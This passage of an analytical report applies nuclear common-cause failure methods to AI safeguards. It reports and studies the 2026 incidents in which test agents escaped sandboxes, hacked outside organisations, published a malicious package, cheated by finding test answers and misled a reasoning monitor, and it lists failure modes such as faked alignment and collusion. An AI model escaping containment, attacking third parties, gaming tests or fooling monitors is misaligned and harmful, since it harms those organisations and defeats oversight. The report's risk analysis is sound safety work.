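Failures with unknown causes create a less obvious bias. The database has only two joint failures of unknown cause but 437.6 independent ones. Wishart and colleagues suggest that analysts may spend more time working out the cause of a joint failure than of an independent one. If some of the independent failures of unknown cause were environmental, they are missing from the environmental denominator, and the environmental alpha factor is too high. Part of the gap between 0.0347 and 0.0107 could therefore come from how causes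 were coded.

Another part may come from events that do not belong in the calculation. Between 2006 and 2020 there were 21 joint failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. Their α_2 is 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues argue that risk models should treat these failures as consequences of the debris, because the same debris can force the reactor to shut down. Spreading the failures evenly over all emergencies overstates the risk on an ordinary day and understates it when debris is entering the intake. The high figures for strainers probably reflect some of the same events.

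Ma, Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems. If redundant copies of the same software fail together, that is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. But if one control system fails and disables several pumps, analysts should include this dependence directly in the plant model instead of accounting for it with an alpha factor.

Dividing the data also leaves fewer failures in each part, so the prior determines most of the estimate. Wishart and colleagues report that about a quarter of the cause-specific entries have an error factor above 20, and 5 per cent above 10,000. The error factor is commonly the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so at 20 the data have hardly constrained the estimate. Wishart and colleagues would drop all such entries and use expert judgement where a model requires a value.

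Ma, Zhang and colleagues are also cautious about the cause-specific figures. They note that the database's cause categories often match poorly with the deficiencies the regulator has to assess, and that each cause group still mixes dissimilar equipment. They prefer the estimates based on component-specific priors, which seems the better choice on present evidence because it is much easier to tell a pump from a strainer than to settle on a single cause for a failure.

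### Subjective weights

The basis for a weight such as 0.1 is open to question, and a small change in it can matter when there are few joint failures. In the data for groups of three pumps, n_3 is only 3.4, so changing the weight on a triple failure from 0.1 to 0.5 in a single event would raise α_3 by about 12 per cent.

The database's managers rely on fixed scales and repeated review. Two analysts check every event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience, and outside experts do a final review. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder still accept that identifying and coding events depends on engineering judgement, and say that studies should account for the resulting uncertainty. The reviews probably make the coding more consistent, but they can't establish that slightly degraded components would fail one time in ten.

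Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure. About a third of the joint events from 2006 to 2020 involve instruments whose settings had drifted out of tolerance. Wishart and colleagues suspect that many of these instruments would still have done their job, in which case the events don't belong in a failure database. They concede that these events have a limited direct effect on the estimates, because analysts already leave them out of the priors and most of the pooled estimates.

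### Assumed symmetry and transferable ratios

The standard alpha-factor model also assumes all components in a group are interchangeable, so that any two pumps out of three are equally likely to fail together. In the invented example from O'Connor and Mosleh, pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. Counting only the causes each pair shares, they get an alpha factor of 0.039 for pumps 1 and 2 and 0.001 for pumps 1 and 3, whereas the standard model would use one value for both pairs.

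Their remedy, the partial alpha factor model, adds up the contributions of the causes that particular components share. If an operator gives each pump a different maintenance team, the estimated probability of the pumps failing together falls. If the components share every cause, the model gives the same result as the standard one.

The argument for keeping the simpler model is that it needs little or no data from the plant itself. The partial model needs the causes of single failures as well as joint ones, and the NRC database has recorded these only since 2004. O'Connor and Mosleh argue that dividing the data does not worsen the estimate of total failure probability, even if the individual parameters become harder to estimate. But they acknowledge that their model uses the same kind of ratio and has most of the same problems.

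One such problem is the assumption that a ratio from the industry applies to any plant. If an operator halves the number of single pump failures by replacing worn parts more often, the probability of a joint failure in the model also halves, even if the operator did nothing about shared procedures or the water supply. The NRC warns that uncertainties in these models can in some cases cause the opposite error, overstating the potential for common-cause failure and affecting the agency's decisions. It has discussed revising its guidance on how analysts define component groups.

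### Fewer events to learn from

The fall in US common-cause events was steady, as the annual averages from Ma, Zhang and colleagues show:

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete failures per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The decline doesn't necessarily change the alpha factors. If single failures became rarer at the same pace, the ratio would stay the same and only its uncertainty would grow. The uncertainty would grow because the estimates use a moving window of fifteen years, and each update replaces five older years with five that have fewer events. At 3.3 events a year, a full window would contain about 50 joint failures across all types of equipment, and only seven or eight of them would be complete.

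Keeping older data would give analysts more events, but the extra events would come from a period when joint failures were much more common. The database's managers have already moved the starting year from 1980 to 1985, then to 1991 and 1997, so that those years don't distort the results. Priors let analysts make an estimate even for equipment with no joint failures, and this is the best argument for the present method. But the priors come from the same shrinking pool of events, so they will become less certain too.

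As of July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory planned to do the next update that year, once the 2025 data were available. The update will cover 2011 to 2025 and replace the general prior with component-specific ones. If joint failures continued at the 2017–2020 rate, the new window contains roughly 90, a little over half as many as the previous window.

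## Rescaling events between systems with different redundancy

Recorded joint failures are few, and they are spread across redundant groups of different sizes. Between 1997 and 2015, US plants had nine joint failures with an "other" or unknown cause: two in groups of two components, two in groups of three, two in groups of four, one in a group of six and two in groups of eight. An analyst who used only groups of the same size would have two events for a plant with four pumps and none for a plant with five.

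Analysts therefore adapt events from groups of other sizes. They first judge whether an event could have happened in the system they are studying, then work out how many components it would have disabled there. They call the second step mapping down if the new group is smaller than the original and mapping up if it is larger. Someone applying a joint failure of two AI safeguards to a system with four would likewise have to work out how many of the four would have failed.

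These steps can matter more than the choice of model. Two benchmark exercises in 1987, one European and one Scandinavian, found that the common-cause model analysts used made little difference as long as their data were consistent.

### Judging whether an event applies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports a general view that common-cause failures are specific to each plant. Since no plant has enough of these events of its own, the IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends that analysts collect events from many plants and reinterpret each one as if it had happened at the plant under study. The IAEA calls the result a "pseudo plant specific" database.

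Under the NRC's 1998 guidelines on modelling common-cause failures, the analyst expresses this judgement as two applicability factors, one for the root cause and one for the coupling factor. Each can be 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, and the analyst multiplies the event's impact vector by both.

The plugged radiators at Maine Yankee had the vector [0, 0, 0.9, 0.1]. If another plant also has three generators with radiators but its staff clean them more often, the analyst might give the root cause a factor of 0.5. If any plugging there would be just as likely to affect all the radiators, the coupling factor is 1 and the vector becomes [0, 0, 0.45, 0.05]. The entries add up to only 0.5 because the analyst sees an even chance that the event could not have happened there. For a plant whose generators have no radiators, the root-cause factor is 0 and the event is not counted.

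Sometimes the root cause applies but the coupling does not. The pump that failed in a humid room had an unsealed control cabinet. Several pumps would fail this way only if the steam reached several unsealed cabinets. At a plant that keeps each pump in a separate room, the root cause might get a 1 and the coupling factor only 0.1.

Equipment details can also change what counts as a failure. The IAEA tells analysts not to count a diesel generator as failed if one air-start motor is lost but the generator has a spare. At a plant whose generators have only one motor each for air starting, the same fault would stop the engine from starting.

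The scale is coarse. If one analyst rates both factors 0.5 and another rates both 0.1, their weights for the event differ by a factor of 25. The work is also slow. The IAEA recommends it as much for what analysts learn about possible failures as for better estimates.

Analysts disagree about whether to keep events whose causes plants have since corrected. Some argue for dropping them because they can't happen again in the same way, so keeping them would overstate the risk.

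However, plants try to correct the cause of nearly every serious failure. If analysts dropped every corrected event, they would have hardly any left and would estimate a rate close to zero, even though new joint failures keep occurring. A past event is also evidence about similar weaknesses that nobody has found. A repair may also remove only part of the cause. Staff can reseal a control cabinet without changing the inattention or poor procedure that left it open, which the IAEA considers the root cause in that example.

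Dropping corrected events also distorts the alpha factors unless analysts drop corrected single failures too. In the pump data, 7.25 of about 462 failure events disabled both pumps. If analysts discarded half of these double failures as corrected, α_2 would fall from 0.0157 to 0.0079. But if plants had also corrected the causes of half the single failures, α_2 should not have changed. It seems safer to keep a corrected event at full weight unless the plant under study has made the same correction and the analyst discounts single failures by the same standard.

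### Mapping down to a smaller group

Suppose two pumps failed in a group of four, and an analyst wants to know what the same event would have done to a group of two. The analyst treats the smaller group as two pumps drawn at random from the four. Of the six possible pairs, one contains both failed pumps, one contains both working pumps, and four contain one of each. The event therefore counts as 1/6 of a double failure, 4/6 of a single failure and 1/6 of an event with no failures.

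In general, if k components failed in a group of m, the probability that exactly j failed components end up in a smaller group of M is

C(k, j) × C(m − k, M − j) / C(m, M)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The mapping-down formulas in Appendix C of the NRC's 1998 guidelines follow the same rule. For a group of four mapped to a group of two, it gives:

| Failures in the group of four | None of two | One of two | Both |
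| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Maine Yankee vector becomes [0, 0.6, 0.4] when mapped from three generators to two. If two of the three failed, a random pair includes both failed generators one time in three, which contributes 0.3 to the last entry. If all three failed, both generators in any pair failed, which adds the other 0.1.

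Mapping down requires no new parameter, but it relies on the alpha-factor model's assumption that components are interchangeable. Suppose pumps 1 and 2 share a room and a steam leak disables both, while pumps 3 and 4 in the next room keep working. At a plant with two pumps in one room, the same leak would probably disable both, but the formula gives that outcome a probability of only 1/6.

Analysts also have to rescale independent failures, because a group of two has half as many components to fail as a group of four. The US data do not include the size of the groups in which independent failures happened, so analysts use the average size of the groups that had joint failures. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder acknowledge that this is usually the wrong average.

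The nine joint failures with an "other" or unknown cause show how much this can matter. Their groups had 4.44 components on average, so the 922 independent failures in the same category became 922 × 2 / 4.44, or 415, for groups of two. If the true average had been three, the number would have been 615 and the alpha factor about a third lower. The error probably tends to overstate the alpha factor, since a larger group gives two components more chances to fail together and is therefore overrepresented among joint failures.

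### Mapping up to a larger group

Mapping up is harder because the analyst has to guess what would have happened to components the original system did not have. This step drew early doubts but became standard practice.

Analysts use the binomial failure-rate model. In this model, shared causes arrive as "shocks" that reach every component in a group. Each component then fails with probability ρ (rho), independently of the others. The probability that a shock disables exactly k of m components is

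C(m, k) × ρ^k × (1 − ρ)^(m − k)

If ρ is 0.1, a shock to a group of four components leaves all of them working 66 per cent of the time, disables one 29 per cent of the time and disables two 5 per cent of the time. Fewer than one shock in 200 disables three or more.

Suppose pumps A and B both failed in a group of two. To map this event to a group of four, the analyst imagines two more pumps, C and D, exposed to the same shock. With ρ at 0.1, C and D both survive with probability 0.9² = 0.81, exactly one fails with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01.

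These probabilities add up to one, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder also adjust for shocks that would have caused no recorded failure in a plant with only A and B. In a group of four, a shock can disable C and D while A and B keep working. Five of the six possible pairs include A or B, and the model makes all six equally likely, so the analyst multiplies the number of double failures by 6/5, which raises 0.81 to 0.972. The other two numbers stay the same because any three of the four pumps must include A or B.

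The total is now 1.162 events. It exceeds one because a larger group has some joint failures that a smaller one could not have revealed. The results for different values of ρ are:

| ρ | Two of four fail | Three fail | All four fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.027 | 0.255 | 0.7225 | 1.0045 |
| Lethal shock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

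A lethal shock is a cause that is certain to make every component in a group fail, whatever the group's size. Contaminated fuel might be one if every generator draws on the same tank. The analyst can rescale such an event without a model, because two failures out of two become four out of four in a system with four components.

A lethal shock to a group of two looks the same in the record as an ordinary shock that happened to disable both components. Only the description of the event can help the analyst tell them apart, and classifying the shock as lethal raises the number of complete failures it counts as from 0.01 or 0.25 to 1. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found only three events coded as lethal shocks between 1997 and 2015 and expect them to have little effect on the estimates. But at a ρ of 0.5, each lethal shock to a pair adds as many complete failures as four ordinary double failures.

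For any two group sizes, their general formula for the expected number of events with K failures in the larger group is

n_K(M) = C(M, K) / [C(M, K) − C(M − m, K)] × Σ_k C(M − m, K − k) × ρ^(K − k) × (1 − ρ)^(M − m − K + k) × n_k(m)

Here m is the size of the original group, M is the size of the larger one, and n_k(m) is the number of original events with k failures, where k is at least one. C(a, b) is zero if b is larger than a. The sum covers the ways in which the additional components could bring the number of failures up to K. The fraction in front adds the events that the smaller group could not have revealed, and for double failures mapped from two to four it equals 6/5. (Several intermediate lines in the report's worked example have a wrong exponent, but the general formula is correct.)

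### A disputed formula

The general formula disagrees with one entry in the NRC's 1998 table for mapping up. For double failures in a group of four, based on n_1 single and n_2 double failures in a group of two, the two versions are:

- 1998 table: (5/2) × ρ(1 − ρ)n_1 + (1 − ρ)²n_2
- General formula: (12/5) × ρ(1 − ρ)n_1 + (6/5) × (1 − ρ)²n_2

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder believe the older version is an error. It gives 0.81 instead of 0.972 for one double failure and a ρ of 0.1. A 2007 version of the table, which extends to groups of six, has nine more entries that differ from the general formula.

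Calling these entries errors is probably too strong. Both versions make up for the unseen double failure of C and D. The general formula increases the count for all five visible pairs by a fifth. The older one leaves the count for the pair A and B unchanged and increases the count for the four mixed pairs, such as A and C, by a quarter. Both versions give the same expected total if the data contain single and double failures in the proportions that the binomial model predicts. This is true of all ten disputed entries.

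More seriously, the data usually don't contain single failures in those proportions. If a shock disables only pump A at a plant with two pumps, analysts mostly classify the failure as independent. At a plant with four pumps, the same shock might also have disabled pump C.

Under the model, analysts who map only double failures from groups of two to groups of four recover all the expected failures of four pumps, half the failures of three and a fifth of the failures of two, whatever the value of ρ. With the older formula, the last fraction would be a sixth. Mapping up can therefore miss most of the partial failures in a larger group, even when ρ is correct.

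### Estimating rho

In the NRC's existing method, analysts estimate ρ from an event's own impact vector:

ρ = Σ i(i − 1)f_i / [(m − 1) × Σ i × f_i]

where f_i is the vector's entry for i failures. For a double failure in a group of two, the formula gives 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, which would turn every such event into a complete failure of any larger group. To prevent this, the NRC's analysts set a maximum of 0.85. They found this far too conservative and lowered it to 0.50 in 2003. The change reduced the number of complete failures that a double failure adds to a group of four from 0.72 to 0.25.

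The formula gives exactly 0.5 for a double failure in a group of three, and 1 for a triple failure. So for any clear multiple failure in a group of two or three, it gives a value at or above the current maximum. In these cases the analysts' choice of maximum, not the data, determines ρ.

The formula gives such high values because it assumes that analysts can also identify the shocks that disabled only one component. Without them, shocks look more destructive than they are. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder propose a new method that uses only events with at least two failures and corrects for the missing ones. For groups of three, their equation simplifies to

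ρ = 3n_3 / (n_2 + 3n_3)

With nine double failures and one triple failure, ρ is 3 / 12 = 0.25. The existing formula would give 0.57 for the same ten events, which the maximum would reduce to 0.50. At a ρ of 0.25, a double failure in a pair counts as 0.06 complete failures of a group of four, a quarter of the number at 0.50.

The new method excludes lethal shocks, because in those events ρ is 1 by definition. Including them would make ordinary shocks look more destructive.

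Events in groups of two also can't be used to estimate ρ. Once analysts have set single failures aside, every remaining event in a pair is a double failure, whatever the value of ρ. These events, however many there are, therefore give no information about how likely a third component would have been to fail. An analyst who maps up from pairs has to take ρ from larger groups and assume that their shocks are similar to those in pairs.

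If the larger groups have had no failures of three or more components, the method gives a ρ of zero. That would mean a shared cause could never disable more than two components, which is as implausible as an alpha factor of zero.

For groups larger than three, analysts have to solve the equations numerically. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder describe two ways to do this. One estimates a single ρ from all group sizes together. The other estimates a separate ρ for each size, but they know of no best way to combine the results. They tried the new process on pump data and left open whether to adopt it for the priors. They also had no ready way to calculate the uncertainty in ρ, because the impact vectors contain fractional counts.

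Using a single ρ for all shocks may understate the risk of complete failure. Suppose half of all shocks are mild, with a ρ of 0.1, and half are severe, with a ρ of 0.9. The average ρ is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.25 that a shock that disabled both pumps in a pair would have disabled two more. But nearly all double failures come from severe shocks, which disable both pumps 81 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for mild shocks. The correct probability is therefore about 0.80. An accurate average ρ isn't enough to estimate this risk, though the example doesn't show that the old maximum of 0.85 was right.

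### Rescaled events in the priors

The same few events can produce estimates for many group sizes. Of the nine joint failures with an "other" or unknown cause, six were partial, and none of these happened in a group larger than eight. After mapping, they count as 4.2 events in groups of two and 8.7 in groups of sixteen. The higher count for groups of sixteen adds no evidence, and the data for that size come mostly from the assumed ρ.

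When analysts fit a curve to complete failures, they also shift some of the count from one group size to another. In this category, both events in groups of two were complete failures, and none of the four events in groups of three and four were. The fitted curve puts the share of complete failures at 58 per cent in groups of two and 37 per cent in groups of three, so the count falls from 2 to 1.16 in groups of two and rises from 0 to 0.74 in groups of three.

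With so few events, the curve can also give impossible results. For environmental causes, the fitted share of complete failures fell below zero in larger groups, and the analysts had to adjust the curve by hand. They also note that the curve treats lethal shocks like other complete failures, although lethal shocks should be mapped directly.

### Groups that span reactor units

At a site with several reactors, an analyst first has to decide how large the group is. Suppose two reactors have two emergency diesel generators each, and operators can connect any generator to either reactor. The analyst could treat the generators as two groups of two or one group of four.

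The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a risk model that used all three of these groups at once. Because the groups overlap, the same failure can be counted more than once. For a model of one reactor, the NRC proposes keeping that reactor's own pair and the group of four.

It also proposes grouping components when analysts use the same data for their individual failure rates. This would leave out a backup generator of a very different type, even though the same staff may maintain it. The NRC accepts that this understates the risk. In 1998, for example, the packing failed in both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven pump at one plant, although the pumps were supposed to provide diversity.

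NRC staff worry about the opposite error in groups that span reactors, because the alpha factors come from single units. To check how strong the coupling between units is, they searched 341 US common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 for similar failures at neighbouring units at about the same time. They found ten cross-unit events, three of them complete. Six of the ten involved strainers, which debris or ice in the water can clog at both units.

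Until better estimates are available, the NRC recommends multiplying the alpha factors for joint failures by 0.1 in groups that span units. For four diesel generators, this lowers the probability that all four fail from 4.6 in 100,000 to 4.6 in a million. If one generator has already failed, the probability of losing the other three to the same cause falls from 1.7 in 1,000 to 1.7 in 10,000.

The ratio of ten events to 341, about 3 per cent, understates the coupling between units. Some of the 341 events presumably happened at sites with only one reactor, where a failure could not have spread to another. The review also could not detect a shared cause that disabled only one component at each unit. The ten cross-unit events take up 28 lines in the NRC's list, because the database records each unit separately. If each line is one of the 341 events, about 8 per cent of them had a counterpart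 at another unit, which is closer to the recommended factor of 0.1.

The share also varies greatly between types of failure. Four of the five recorded events in which debris bypassed a strainer appear in the list of cross-unit events. For these failures and for battery chargers, the NRC recommends a factor of 0.2 or more. Five events are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that coupling between units can be almost as strong as coupling within a unit when the cause is in their shared environment.

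Idaho National Laboratory's cross-unit study is meant to replace these provisional factors for diesel generators, service water pumps and strainers. The NRC expected the study to be finished by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Ma, Zhang and colleagues still described it as planned. There will probably be too few events for the usual Bayesian update, so the NRC expects analysts to calculate the parameters directly from the failure data. The results may therefore be very uncertain.

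The international database could help, since Brück and colleagues counted 87 multi-unit events in it, nearly nine times as many as the NRC's review found. The counts are not directly comparable, because the international database also includes minor impairments. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) is mainly meant to help designers, operators and regulators understand how such failures happen. To estimate the strength of coupling from the 87 events, analysts would also need to know how many other events at multi-reactor sites stayed within one unit.

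## What would count as a component, a group and a shared cause in AI

A nuclear analyst can usually point to the pumps in a group and count them. AI developers who wanted to keep similar records would first have to agree on what to count. The nuclear fields translate roughly as follows:

| Nuclear field | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | A safeguard, a running copy of a model, or a model that checks another's work | Deciding whether its prompt, settings and surrounding software belong to it |
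| Component group | Components that do the same job and face the same causes | Safeguards often differ in kind |
| Component state | Failed, degraded, beginning to fail or working | Staff sometimes switch a safeguard off on purpose |
| Test interval | Time between checks that a safeguard works | A model update can make last week's check worthless |
| Detection | A live monitor, a later review of logs or an outside complaint | A failure that harms nobody may go unnoticed |
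| Exposure | Requests, test runs or months of operation | One wrong setting can affect thousands of runs |
| Independent failures | Cases in which one safeguard failed and another held | Developers have little reason to record them |

Independent failures are easy to overlook. If a classifier misses a dangerous request and a monitor then blocks the result, no harm occurs, but the miss still counts in the denominator of the alpha factor.

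### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had got out of its isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

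This news led a competitor, Anthropic, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, which tests models for several developers. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed.

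OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models had a similar fault. A day later Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had a different problem, because it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

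| Test environment | Developers of the models | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own | OpenAI | Unknown flaw in third-party software |
| Irregular's | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Misconfiguration left internet access open |
| UK AISI's | Anthropic, OpenAI | Deliberate internet access, without clear limits on its use |

These accounts name three developers and three immediate causes. News reports are less reliable about the causes. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* attributes all the incidents revealed by then to Irregular's environment, which contradicts OpenAI and UK AISI.

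A fourth developer, China's Moonshot, is a less clear case. Its Kimi K3 model reached the internet during a test by the US firm Frontier Security and found the test answers there, but it did not hack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

### Three possible groups

The incidents can be sorted into component groups in at least three ways, and the meaning of "failure" changes with each:

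| Group | Failure | Degraded state | Near miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layered safeguards around one model | A safeguard lets through something it should stop | It catches the problem late or only sometimes | All the safeguards but one fail |
| Copies of one model | A copy takes a harmful action outside its task | It starts such an action, then stops unprompted | It attempts the action, but a safeguard blocks it |
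| Models from different developers that check each other | A checker approves a harmful action | It notices the problem but rates it too low to raise an alarm | Only one checker objects |

Developers most need to know about layered safeguards, and one of Anthropic's follow-up tests gives a good example of a cause that two safeguards would share. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later found that a new type of monitor, which reads this reasoning, would have missed the incident because the reasoning misled it too. The same false claim would have defeated both the model's safety training and the monitor. It would not have defeated every safeguard, because the misuse classifiers on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked the attack.

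Layered safeguards fit the alpha-factor model poorly because it assumes the components in a group are interchangeable, and a network barrier and a monitor are not. An analyst would have to estimate a separate value for each pair of safeguards or build the dependence into the risk model.

Copies of one model are much more alike, but they are usually not redundant. A second copy is mostly another chance for something to go wrong, rather than a backup like a second pump in a plant. The relevant quantity is therefore how many copies misbehave at once, not whether all of them do.

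UK AISI's figures show that identical copies of a model don't all fail on the same task. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused access credentials that another developer's agent had left online.

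Models that check each other are the closest match to a group of pumps, since they do the same job and each is supposed to catch what the others miss. Yang's pairs of AI reviewers were such groups. The models in the summer incidents were not, because no developer's model was checking another's.

Whichever group an analyst chooses, they have to record the state of a component separately from the harm. The Kimi K3 incident harmed nobody, but the test's isolation failed completely. Recording the incident only as a near miss would hide that failure.

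### One shared cause or several

If the component is isolation, meaning the measures that keep a test off the internet, then the group for Irregular is the isolation of each customer's tests. Isolation failed completely for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

A nuclear analyst would probably code the root cause as a human action or an inadequate procedure. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the company had not configured the tests' isolation controls, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. The coupling factor is the shared contractor, and confidence in a shared cause is high.

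The timing is less obvious, because Anthropic's incidents began in January but nobody noticed the open connection until July. The timing factor depends on when someone last tested the isolation, as it would for a hidden fault in a standby pump. If nobody tested the isolation during those months, all the failures fall within one test interval and the timing factor is also high. The impact vector for the three developers is then [0, 0, 0, 1], which means one triple failure.

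The size of the group is uncertain too. ITPro notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer. If Irregular tested Google's models with the same open connection, all four components failed, even if Google's models attacked nobody. If it isolated Google's tests properly, three of the four failed and the event was partial. The analyst needs a record of the whole group to tell these cases apart.

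Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports counting the incidents as one event, because it attributes the later disclosures to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and traces that issue to a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, reports that its first three incidents each used a different scenario. The accounts may be compatible. Irregular concentrates on a scenario whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, which also occurred in OpenAI's account and in one of Anthropic's incidents. In that case, the open connection would be common to all the incidents, while only some would involve the shared name.

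Arguably, this wasn't a common-cause failure at all. If one setting controlled the isolation for every customer, only one component failed, and several developers depended on it. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling the dependence directly in a similar case, where one control system disables several pumps. If Irregular set up each customer's tests separately and repeated the mistake, several components failed and the usual coding applies. OpenAI's reference to "the same testing environment" suggests a single component, but the public accounts don't confirm it.

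Analysts would have to judge separately whether OpenAI's own incident belongs to the same event. One useful test is whether a single correction would have prevented both. Closing Irregular's open connection would not have fixed the software flaw at OpenAI, and fixing that flaw would not have helped Irregular. I expect most analysts would rate the shared cause low for isolation.

 With a weight of 0.1 on a shared event, the two environments give

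0.1 × [0, 0, 1] + 0.9 × [0, 2, 0] = [0, 1.8, 0.1]

A medium rating would give [0, 1, 0.5], with five times as many joint failures from the same facts.

The answer changes if the component is the misuse classifier. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all turned such protections off for the same reason, which was to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic judges that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The nuclear codes have no state for equipment that staff disabled on purpose, so an AI record would need to add one.

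UK AISI's incident doesn't belong in the isolation group, because its tests were never meant to be offline.

The count also depends on the unit counted. One underlying fault in Irregular's environment affected three developers and led to at least six incidents in at least nine runs. Public databases already differ on this. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines the three developers' cases, while AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists Meta's as a separate incident.

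Exposure raises the same problem. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate mostly reflects how seldom a model went looking for real targets, rather than how reliable the isolation was. The isolation may have been missing in every run of the affected tests, and the right denominator for its failure rate is the number of separately configured environments.

Unlike nuclear analysts, AI analysts can rerun part of an event. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, so an analyst might code it as degraded. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack. The stop was therefore partly luck, and a value close to 1 would be fairer than the usual 0.5 for a degraded component. Rerun results could replace some of the subjective weights in an impact vector, although a model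 may behave differently in a reconstruction than it did on the real internet.

### What could couple failures at different developers

Shared contractors have the most direct evidence, since one company's mistake exposed three developers' tests.

The evidence for shared software is weaker. The flaw in OpenAI's incident was in a third-party product, so any other developer running the same version would have had it too, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that another developer was harmed by it. In the Kimi K3 case, Frontier Security was using UK AISI's sandbox software, according to RANE (2026). Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* that the firm blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while UK AISI blamed the firm's configuration. Other users of the software are also exposed if it made that configuration mistake easy, but not if the mistake was peculiar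 to one firm.

Copied practices played a part. UK AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in tests of advanced models. It had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Organisations that copy a practice can also adopt outdated assumptions behind it.

Similar training methods are a plausible cause of similar behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, mentions an earlier UK AISI finding that every advanced model it tested for cheating had cheated. We would expect this if developers' training rewards task success too narrowly, but the finding doesn't identify the cause. Even a developer with full access may not find the cause of a behaviour. For example, Anthropic searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's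 biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Overlapping training data could plausibly cause shared failures, but incidents provide little evidence that it does. Several developers could train on the same false or planted text. Dung and Mai cite research that links one kind of broad misbehaviour to "evil" personas that a model learns from its initial training text, so developers who use similar text may get models with similar personas. Training one model on another's outputs could also pass on the other model's errors. The summer disclosures offer no evidence for either factor. Measurements of how often different developers' models make the same errors are a better source of evidence.

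The incidents also suggest that using the same model in several places is a coupling factor. Mythos 5 was involved both in Irregular's environment and at UK AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol both at UK AISI and in OpenAI's own incident.

### Building a list of causes

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven general failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The techniques are:

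- RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- RLAIF, which uses another AI's ratings
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act
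- iterated amplification, in which people split tasks into parts for AIs and train on the combined results

The table lists the techniques that they clearly mark as vulnerable:

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques |
| --- | --- |
| Extreme or sudden growth in capability | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| A model only pretends to share its developers' goals | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
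| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Safety training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' common training pipeline and common assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which makes them a more promising combination if developers can get them to work together.

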